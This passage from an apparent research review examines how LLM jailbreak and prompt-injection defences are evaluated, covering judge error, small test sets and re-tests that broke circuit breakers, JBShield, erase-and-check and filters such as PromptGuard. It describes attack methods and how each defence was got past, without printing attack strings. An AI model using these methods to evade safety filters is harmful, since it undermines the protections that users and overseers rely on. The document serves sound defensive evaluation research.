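Small test sets make attack success rates imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use fewer requests, sometimes only 40 or 50. The requests may also overlap, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 AdvBench requests for bomb-making instructions.

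Beyer and colleagues then ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes that a careful researcher might not report, such as a different chat format, a different rule for excluding unusual tokens, or lower numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, lowered it to 47%. In another experiment on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single invisible space at the start of the target response cut GCG's success rate by 28%, a drop that could be mistaken for the effect of a defence.

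For the judging step, they compared the HarmBench classifier with a small trained version of StrongREJECT on 5,269,564 responses. These two judges had agreed most closely with people in Souly and colleagues' comparison. Yet the attack success rates based on their verdicts differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, two of which had been specially trained to resist attacks.

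They also pointed out that a judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, an attack that never works still has a 63% chance of being recorded as successful at least once in 100 attempts.

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. They also present two counterarguments, that small samples can be enough when an effect is large and that other areas of machine learning have made progress with flawed measures. The first applies to SmoothLLM's main result, because sampling noise cannot explain a fall in attack success from 98% to below 1%.

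### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, posted in March 2026, makes the most severe criticism of automated judges. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They had people label 6,642 responses, counting partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. They tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack pair.

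On such a set, random guessing is right half the time, and the judges did only slightly better on average. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time. To check whether a different cut-off would help, the researchers also measured the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. For the judge JailJudge on the same model, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it reliable. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

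These figures measure how well judges sort difficult cases, not their accuracy on everything a model writes. The researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's trained version had already flagged as harmful, since labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge gets right and 100 are flagged. A second judge that guesses on those 100 scores 50% on the flagged set and 95% on the full set.

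Mu's study, published six months later, reported more favourable results. It used two sets of human-labelled responses that did not depend on an earlier judge's verdict. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time on the first set and 93% on the second. The best judge, JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. The second set excluded refusals, so easy cases do not explain the whole difference between the two studies. But only 73 of its 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. All 330 came from one model, GPT-4o mini.

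The flagged responses are still informative because they determine the reported success rate. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) So more than three-quarters of the "successes" that people checked were false, at least in this mixture of attacks and models.

The problem was worst for Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly makes random changes to a request and tries again. In one comparison, which allowed up to 10,000 tries, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. The researchers then multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful, and Best-of-N fell to last place. This correction is rough because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, and it suits a test that stops at the first flagged response. If 22% of flagged responses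 are truly harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses to the same request include at least one real success about 92% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request.

Beyer and colleagues did not test any defences, though they expect some to make judging harder. Circuit breakers, a well-known defence, train a model to produce meaningless text when it receives a dangerous request. The researchers cite evidence that a judge wrongly flags responses from these models more often, which would make the defence look worse than it is.

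### Which comparisons are valid

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same definition of success and comparable requests and numbers of attempts. Second, the measurements must be accurate enough that differences between them reflect the systems or attacks rather than the judge's errors. Using the same judge throughout does not ensure this, because it may make different errors on different models or attacks.

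Comparisons between papers usually fail the first condition. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each was allowed. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for DeepInception. When they gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. A baseline with fewer attempts also misleads. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses vary widely, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, but its baseline allowed only one. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the jailbreak's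 apparent advantage over that baseline may have come from the extra attempts.

The choice of test requests can also distort success rates. The same earlier study reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

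Comparisons within a single study are more reliable if the study uses the same requests, attempts and judge throughout, and if somebody has checked the judge's errors separately for each attack and defence. Even a poor judge can detect very large differences. SmoothLLM's test against stored GCG strings meets most of these conditions, and the phrase list's most common error, counting confused replies as jailbreaks, would have made the defence look worse. So those strings probably did stop working, even though the 98% success rate without the defence may include useless answers.

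Smaller differences are much less reliable. In Beyer and colleagues' audit, the two judges' results for a single attack differed by up to 25%, a larger gap than many papers report between their attack and a rival. If two papers use different judges and one reports a success rate ten points higher for its attack, a reader cannot tell which attack is stronger.

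## Later defences that failed under stronger attacks

In October 2023, the month the SmoothLLM preprint appeared, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that research on language models might repeat the faulty evaluations that had held back work on image classifiers. They noted that later tests had found flaws in most proposed defences, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Correcting such results takes up other researchers' time, and meanwhile people may rely on a defence that doesn't protect them.

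To show how easily this could happen again, Schwinn and colleagues chose erase-and-check, a defence against GCG published about a month after the attack. Erase-and-check tries to detect a harmful request even when an attacker has added other text to it. Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker change the request as well. They first removed it, leaving the attack string to supply all the harmful content, but this made the model difficult to attack. They then replaced the revealing words in a request with vague ones and ran GCG as usual to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the original harmful task. The model did so, and the filter flagged neither the vague request nor the attack string.

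The guarantee still held, because it covers only text added to a request that the filter recognises. The demonstration also used only one request. In the printed reply, a promised hacking script is described as working by grouping web addresses, which makes little sense. A judge that looks for useful content might have counted the attack as a failure. But it is still true that if a defence depends on a narrow threat model, an attacker may only need to break one of its conditions.

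### Circuit breakers

In June 2024 a team from the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety proposed a defence meant to work against any attack. The lead author, Andy Zou, had also led the work on GCG. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) described perplexity filters as effective only against attackers who do not adapt, so they knew about the weakness in the 2023 results.

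Their method acts on a model's representations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. The aim is to disrupt these numbers whenever the model starts to produce harmful text, so that the output turns into gibberish or a refusal. Training uses harmful responses, which should trigger the disruption, and harmless conversations, which should not. For harmful text, the researchers compare the representation in the retrained model with the one in the original:

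rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between the two representations)

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes them apart until they are at right angles and then stops. For harmless text, the retention loss is the distance between the two representations, which training keeps small. At step t of T, with α a constant,

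total loss = α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retention loss

Training therefore begins with all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ends with equal weight on both aims.

The researchers argued that the representations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the prompt that produced it, so developers would not have to anticipate each new attack. The researchers tested the defence much more widely than the 2023 defences had been tested, using nine kinds of attack as well as plain requests. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. A version called Cygnet, which added further controls, had a rate of 0.8%. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%, but Llama 3's rate of needless refusals on one test rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

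Two of the nine attacks changed the model's internal numbers directly, to simulate a worst-case attacker. One altered embeddings, the numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. An attacker can adjust these as finely as the colours of an image. This attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on the protected Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama 3. Zou and colleagues limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message, but called the result "the first convincing demonstration" that a defence could make models much safer without losing much of their ability.

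The first re-test appeared the following month. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted the low success rate reported for the embedding attack on circuit breakers, because in other fields an attacker who can make unlimited changes of this kind always succeeds. In the 2023 warning, Leo Schwinn's team had used a similar attack to make Llama 2 7B begin complying with every request, after fewer than nine steps on average. The low rate on circuit breakers therefore suggested that the attack's search was failing.

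Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the original attack and did not tune any of them. They used a search method less sensitive to its step size, started from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated letter, and collected 20 responses during each attack. The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. All three together raised it to 100% on both models.

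The third change also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The researchers checked 20 responses and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, so a few of the final successes might be false. But the judge had also missed three harmful responses out of 20, and the success rate had passed 50% before the extra responses were added.

The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The re-test therefore undermined the claim of worst-case protection but didn't show that circuit breakers were weaker than other methods. It also had little bearing on commercial services, because their users can't access the embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler called this threat model unrealistically strong for closed models and recommended the attack mainly as a sanity check.

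### People with half an hour each

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested circuit breakers under conditions much closer to ordinary use. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they gave experienced testers a chat window and up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers tried each request. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and a language-model judge all approved it.

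They tested four defences based on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers; Cygnet; latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its representations; and DeRTa, which teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of six attacks worked on it. The Cygnet figure in that column comes from the original circuit-breaker paper.

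| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0 | 70.4 |

Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but people broke it more often. On HarmBench requests, 92% of successful human attacks took more than one message. Successful attacks on circuit breakers took 14 minutes on average.

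This did not refute Zou and colleagues, who had claimed protection only for single-turn conversations. But people usually talk to chatbots over several turns, and a defence that fails after the first few messages would give a public chatbot little protection. Li and colleagues warned against comparing the two columns directly, because the human testers had more freedom and cost far more. They also reported no human test of Llama 3 without a defence, so their results do not show how much harder circuit breakers had made the testers' work.

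The testers' comments suggest a drawback that the original benchmarks had largely missed. One wrote that the circuit-breaker defence "destroys all legitimate user requests surrounding the topic", because a single trigger word could turn the conversation into gibberish. This is an anecdote from a tester who spent hours on dangerous subjects, but a doctor or chemist might have the same experience.

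Neither re-test covered the central claim, which concerned single messages of ordinary text, but Nasr and colleagues tested it in October 2025. They trained a language model to write attacks on circuit breakers, and its attacks succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they used. The attacking model had access to the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer, but it changed only the text of the prompt.

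### JBShield

The idea of defending a model through its representations remained popular. In February 2025 *JBShield* (2025) proposed looking for two signals in them. A "toxic" signal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" signal separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. The defence scores each prompt on both and applies the rule

flag the prompt if toxic score ≥ its threshold and jailbreak score ≥ its threshold

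A second component alters the model's representations as it processes the prompt, rather than blocking the prompt. It strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, which is meant to make the model recognise the request as harmful and refuse it. The size of the adjustment to the toxic signal is the average difference in that signal between harmful and harmless examples. Setting up the defence required only 30 examples of each type of prompt.

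The designers tested nine attacks on five open models. The detector was right 95% of the time on average, and the second component cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. For five of the attacks, including GCG and PAIR, they generated 50 new prompts against each protected model. They also tried an adaptive version of GCG that targeted the two signals, and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

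In May 2026, Derya and Sunar of Worcester Polytechnic Institute tested JBShield again in *Revisiting JBShield*. They could not repeat the earlier adaptive test because the original paper did not describe its formula in detail and nobody had published the code, so they designed their own attacks. JBShield's detector flags a prompt only if two signals are both strong, so an attacker needs to suppress only one.

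The attack's success depended on which signal it suppressed. Suppressing the jailbreak signal was easy but produced no harmful answers. Suppressing only the model's tendency to refuse produced harmful answers, but the detector usually caught them, so the attack succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. Suppressing the toxic signal worked half the time. The final attack suppressed both the toxic signal and the tendency to refuse, with a reported success rate of up to 53.4%.

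That last improvement disappears when success is measured over all 100 requests. Derya and Sunar calculated each rate only from the attack strings that their search produced. The simpler attack produced 94 strings, of which 50% worked, and the final attack produced 88, of which 53.4% worked, so each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. The printed formula for the final attack also has a sign, presumably a misprint, that contradicts the description beside it and would push the model towards refusal. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the detector can be beaten, because both attacks still worked on nearly half of all requests.

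Against the second component, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time, well above the zero in the original tests. But in those tests, GCG had succeeded on 64% of requests to Llama 3 without any defence. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests, but JBShield may still have stopped a good share of these attacks. The re-test also covered only one of the five models.

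Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that checks for unusual patterns across several layers of the model. Their strongest attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They described this adaptive test more fully than JBShield's designers had described theirs. But they were testing their own defence, as JBShield's designers were when they got their result of zero.

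### Twelve defences in one study

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, ran the broadest re-test so far, covering twelve defences. They tested only two against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI system reads for a user, such as an email, to make it act against that user. Researchers test both kinds of defence in similar ways, so the prompt injection results are relevant to jailbreak defences too, but only the two jailbreak tests provide direct evidence about them.

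The twelve defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add instructions or repeat the user's request. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that screen text. Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, such as asking a model to repeat a secret word to see whether the suspicious text distracts it.

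All the attacks repeated a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results, and keeping and revising the best prompts. In one, the researchers trained a language model to write attacks, giving it five attempts in each of 32 sessions per request. In another, a language model revised the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries. The researchers also used GCG on one defence and held a public competition with more than 500 participants.

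The table gives attack success rates in per cent. An asterisk marks the two jailbreak defences, and a dash means the study's text gives no figure. For the seven defences marked †, both figures come from the same tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fixed attack was a single standard template. The other figures under "Fixed or original attacks" come from the designers' own tests, and the range for circuit breakers covers the averages for the two models in the original paper.

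| Family | Defence | Fixed or original attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting† | 28 | 99 |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching† | 21 | 95 |
| Prompting | RPO* | – | 98 |
| Training | Circuit breakers* | 4–10 | 100 |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100 |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2 | 96 |
| Filter | Protect AI† | 15 | 90 |
| Filter | PromptGuard† | 26 | 94 |
| Filter | PIGuard† | 0 | 71 |
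| Filter | Model Armor† | 28 | 90 |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | near 0 | 100 |
| Secret knowledge | MELON† | 0 | 89 |

With no defence, the fixed template succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor had done very little on that model even against the easy test. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defence. A new defence tested on GPT-5 Mini with this template would therefore have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

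The results for GPT-5 Mini also contain some evidence in favour of the defences. The search attack succeeded on 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model", which is hard to reconcile with the Spotlighting figure. However, the search ran only once per case and its results vary a good deal between runs, so the true effect may be smaller. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

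An automated attack may raise its score by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of breaking the defence. This was a particular risk in the tests of RPO and circuit breakers, because part of the attacking model's score came from the HarmBench classifier. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model did raise its score just by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers say they checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on weaknesses in the scoring.

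### Humans against automated search

The public competition covered only prompt injection and offered $20,000 in prizes. People and the search attack both tried 29 combinations of defence and model. People broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. However, a combination counted as broken by people if any participant broke it, and sometimes hundreds tried, whereas the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

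These results justify using human testers, but they don't show that a typical person is better than a machine at breaking defences. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say that their search would probably improve with several independent runs, so the gap between 69% and 100% may partly reflect the number of attempts.

Critics often object that such studies assume an unrealistically powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues do assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the defence, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Jain and colleagues had suggested almost the opposite in 2023, proposing to judge attacks by the computation they require. The objection is fair for the attacks that required training a language model, but weaker for the search attack, which typically needed between 13 and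 110 tries when it succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 tries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting.

The choice of defences is a more important limit. The researchers tested each defence separately. They write that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they give no figures. They left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because hidden instructions cannot change an existing plan and the attack would have failed in most of their test cases. Such systems can do only a limited range of tasks, but because they exist, the study is evidence only against the usual ways of defending a model.

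### The same mistakes and the time to correct them

According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers usually test a defence with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general method such as GCG, run unmodified and with little computation. They consider this worse than how researchers tested defences for image classifiers a decade earlier. MetaSecAlign's reported 2% attack success rate came from a fixed collection. Most of JBShield's tests used general attacks that did not take its two signals into account.

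The circuit breakers and JBShield teams nevertheless went further than that. Both tried attacks meant to simulate a stronger opponent, and both stopped when those attacks failed. A better search method and a better starting point were enough to make the embedding attack on circuit breakers succeed more than half of the time. Designers who hope their defence will hold have little reason to keep improving an attack after it fails, unlike outsiders who suspect the defence is weak.

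The table shows how long the re-tests took to appear.

| Defence | First posted | Re-test | Delay in months | What the re-test changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 2023 | October 2023 | 1–2 | Reworded the request |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 | Improved the embedding attack |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | August 2024 | 2 | Used people and several messages |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 | Trained a model to write attacks |
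| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 | Trained a model to write attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 | Searched for new attacks |
| JBShield | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15 | Targeted one of the two signals |

Some of these delays overstate how long a weakness stayed unknown. In July 2024 Schwinn and Geisler mentioned unfinished tests by other people in which hand-written jailbreaks had got past circuit breakers. A month later Li and colleagues cited a web article, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Unlike someone who read only the original paper, a researcher who followed the subject closely would have had doubts long before October 2025.

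The fastest correction, by Schwinn and Geisler, depended on help from the original team, Zou and colleagues, who had released their code and trained models. Schwinn and Geisler modified that code, used the same evaluation script and thanked the team for its assistance. Derya and Sunar had to invent an attack because they could not find the original one. Seven re-tests are too few to prove that openness made corrections faster, particularly as the quickest re-test of circuit breakers also had the narrowest scope.

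### What a breakable filter is still worth

A defence that somebody can break may still prevent much harm. Average-case protection is the share of real attempts that a defence stops. Worst-case protection is how well it withstands the most capable attacker within the threat model. The re-tests measured something close to worst-case protection, and a defence can do badly on that measure while still stopping most people who copy a jailbreak from a website. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call a "useful—but limited" part of a broader strategy because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

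The best recent evidence for this view is *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most jailbreak studies attack a model on its own, whereas commercial services usually screen both the prompt and the response. Xin and colleagues collected 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks, applied nine established jailbreaks to them and passed the prompts and responses through several filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tried, and they concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

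The table gives some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, in per cent. The first column is the attack success rate without a filter. The others give the share of cases that got past both the prompt check and the response check. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts, and CodeChameleon presents it as a programming task. "Adaptive" was adapted to the models it was designed to attack, not to these filters.

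| Attack | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | OpenAI's o3 as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| PAIR | 94 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| DrAttack | 67 | 29 | 26 | 2 |
| CodeChameleon | 42 | 64 | 20 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A case that passes both checks is not necessarily a successful jailbreak, because the model may have refused or given a useless answer. This is why CodeChameleon has a higher figure with OpenAI's moderation filter than with none. The figures are therefore upper limits on how often an attack would succeed against the whole system. With Llama Guard, PAIR could have succeeded at most 9% of the time, compared with 94% on the model alone. The attack that worked best on the model alone was also the easiest for these three filters to detect.

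A filter that checks meaning is much more useful than a perplexity filter, which most of these attacks would pass. But the result that "at least one" filter detects an attack is weaker than it sounds, because a service has to choose its filters in advance, and running all of them would combine their false alarms. Having o3, a reasoning model, read every prompt and response would also be expensive. Xin and colleagues found that the filters still needed a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through.

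More importantly, this evaluation was static, using established attacks that nobody had designed to get past these filters. Meta's PromptGuard flagged at least 94% of the prompts in 43 of the 45 combinations of attack and open model. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search access to PromptGuard's verdicts and confidence scores, it succeeded 94% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the second used a newer version of the filter and tested prompt injection. But the contrast is what one would expect if the filter detects familiar attacks but misses ones designed to avoid it.

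Results from the human competition show that a defence can fail in the worst case and still help on average. In one task on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If each submission had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 20 tries without MELON, and about 575 with it, for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr and colleagues still counted MELON as broken, which was correct by their standard. Such comparisons are unreliable because different people may have worked on each task. For example, the success rate on one model rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard, although a filter can hardly make an attack easier.

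Forcing attackers to make more attempts helps most if the service detects those attempts. Li and colleagues did not penalise their testers for repeated attempts, and suggested that future defences might limit how fast a user can send requests. Someone who needs hundreds of attempts under such a limit may give up or attract attention. This protection weakens once someone shares a working jailbreak, because everyone else then needs only one try.

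Whether stopping most attacks is enough depends on the harm. If a filter stops 95% of attempts to generate abusive messages, the remaining 5% do limited damage. For instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, a single success by a capable attacker may be enough, so the average success rate is a poor measure of the danger. The classifiers on deployed Claude models stop most but not all of the attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, so they give good protection against harms like abusive messages but much less assurance against mass-casualty harms.

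## How preprints became standard references

Many of the defences that researchers were still testing in 2026 first appeared as preprints, papers that their authors post publicly before, or without, acceptance by a journal or conference. Preprint servers screen submissions only for basic problems such as plagiarism, so nobody has to check the results. The lack of peer review only partly explains why weak tests became so influential, because the two filter papers of 2023 already contained most of the warnings that a careful reviewer would have asked for, and reviewers have accepted many other defences whose tests were no better.

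### What the publication records show

Zou and colleagues posted the GCG paper on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, on 27 July 2023 and released their code. Alon and Kamfonas posted their study of perplexity filtering on 27 August, and Jain and colleagues posted their baseline study in September. The arXiv entries for the first two papers name no journal or conference. In July 2024 DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, listed *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* only as a preprint from 2023. These records don't show whether the teams submitted the papers anywhere, or what any reviewers thought of them.

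Most computer-science preprints eventually pass peer review. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 77%. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) puts the share at about 70% for arXiv as a whole, counting papers posted up to the end of 2022. Preprints that never reach a journal or conference are therefore a minority, but still common, and the lack of a venue does not show that their results are wrong.

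Researchers can revise a preprint at any time, so it should be easy to add a warning when later work casts doubt on its results. SmoothLLM did revise its claims. But Alon and Kamfonas last revised their paper on 7 November 2023, and Zou and colleagues last revised theirs on 20 December, so neither paper mentions the tests that other researchers ran from 2024 onwards.

### From first posting to standard test

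Posting early helps a paper collect citations. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about preprints. Nine described posting them as a norm in their field, and thirteen gave visibility as a reason to post. Several worried that another team would publish the same idea first. One compared posting on arXiv to insurance, explaining that people writing papers need something to cite and will cite someone else's work if a researcher's own is not available.

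The early filter papers fit this description. In October 2023 Liu and colleagues, who designed one of the two attacks called AutoDAN, cited both papers for the claim that a simple filter could detect GCG's strings. The older paper had been online for less than ten weeks. The fifteen interviews are too few to show how common such behaviour is, and they did not concern jailbreak research in particular, but there were few other papers on the subject to cite at the time.

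GCG was easy to build on because its code had been released. Alon and Kamfonas used it to produce their test prompts, and SmoothLLM took its list of refusal phrases from GCG, so a weak way of measuring success spread along with the attack. On a later web page, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues credit their paper with "sparking a gold rush of research" on jailbreaks and defences. They have an interest in making this claim, but the number of papers that used GCG as a reference point supports it.

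The best evidence on why researchers adopt some work and ignore the rest concerns benchmarks, not defences. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, all they could find from November 2022 to November 2024 that met their criteria. They compared these with 382 other papers on the same subjects. They measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations, because nobody records which benchmarks researchers use. Two doctoral researchers also tried to run each benchmark's code, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging.

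A benchmark's citation rate rose with the prominence of its best-known author, as measured by the h-index (the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Benchmarks with working code also had higher citation rates than those with no accessible code. Scores for code quality, such as ease of maintenance, had no significant relationship with citations.

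Whether a journal or conference had published the benchmark made no significant difference either, but with 31 papers, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if publication status had no effect, was 0.072, only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Chu and colleagues also point out that their correlations do not establish causes. Well-known researchers may attract citations because of their reputation, the better quality of their work, or both.

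Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Chu and colleagues write that the other 61% require modifications, but their figures imply that only about 29% ran after modification. Another 10% had scripts that would not run at all, and the rest offered no code. Modifications can make results hard to compare, because two teams that fix the same benchmark in different ways may end up running different tests. Re-testing an attack or defence is often harder still, because only 44% of the other 382 papers had public code.

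Once several papers have used a defence as a baseline, later researchers tend to include it for comparison, whether or not it suits their attack. Surveys then routinely bring the result to readers who may never open the original paper. The February 2025 survey, for example, repeated the claim that SmoothLLM reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, 16 months after that claim was first made.

Some of those readers work outside research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence cited in public comments on AI regulation. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the commenter cited them. The share did not differ significantly between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should rise because many were recent. The study shows that a large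 share of the research reaching regulators has not yet been peer reviewed, but it does not treat peer review as a measure of quality or show that any regulator relied on a faulty paper.

Journals in other fields have also become more willing to cite preprints. Miura and Sakata found that at the peak in 2021, nearly 19% of articles in long-established biology and medicine journals cited at least one preprint that had not appeared in a journal within two years of posting. These journals still cited preprints ten to twenty times less often than if their authors had chosen among all available papers regardless of type, and the preference for preprints fell by about half between 2021 and 2022. Miura and Sakata suggest that experience with unreliable preprints during the COVID-19 pandemic reduced trust in them, though they cannot test this directly with their data.

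### What happened to one caveat

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reported that the perplexity filter withstood informed attackers, with the most important caveat being that this held "with currently available optimizers", meaning the automatic search methods of 2023. The abstract also includes this caveat, attributing the difficulty of adaptive attacks to the weakness of these methods and the amount of computation they require. It leaves open whether better methods would defeat the defences.

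Jain and colleagues' own results hinted that the search could be improved. Their main adaptive attack used strings of 20 tokens, which succeeded 32% of the time and passed the windowed filter 17% of the time. Strings of ten tokens succeeded 52% of the time and passed the filter 32% of the time. The researchers reported these averages separately, so they do not show how often the same string did both. But because simply halving the length helped this much, the search could probably be improved further.

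Later researchers treated the caveat in different ways. In autumn 2023, Kashif Imteyaz presented *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* in a graduate course at Northeastern University. In his slides, he kept to the study's modest aim, which was to test existing safeguards, not design new ones. Liu and colleagues did not need the caveat, because they cited the filter papers only to show that ordinary GCG strings were easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues, who built the other AutoDAN, took the caveat as a challenge and designed a better search.

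*Don't Say No* (2024) dropped the caveat and presented one search method's failure as a limit on string searches in general, which is the clearest distortion. By contrast, the circuit-breaker paper of June 2024 described perplexity filters as effective only against attackers who do not adapt. *SoK*, the 2025 survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues, likewise limited its claims about both 2023 filters to GCG-style attacks.

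Boreiko and colleagues are harder to classify. They cite both filter papers for the statement that perplexity filters are "established input-level defenses", with no caveat in that sentence. "Established" may mean only that such filters are widely used, and the same paper later breaks them with adapted attacks. But someone who read only the introduction could reasonably take the word to mean that the filters had been shown to work.

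These examples are not a representative sample of the papers that cite Jain and colleagues, but they suggest that specialists did not simply forget the caveat. Some repeated it, some tried to overcome it, and at least one team used the result to make a stronger claim than the evidence allowed.

A second caveat, that the filter also blocks harmless prompts, had less influence on later tests. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and wrote that losing one harmless query in ten "would be untenable". They suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, instead of discarding them. Many later attack papers still tested the filter alone, so their attacks beat a setup that Jain and colleagues had advised against. This probably made little difference for fluent attacks, since a prompt that does not look suspicious would never reach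 the second defence.

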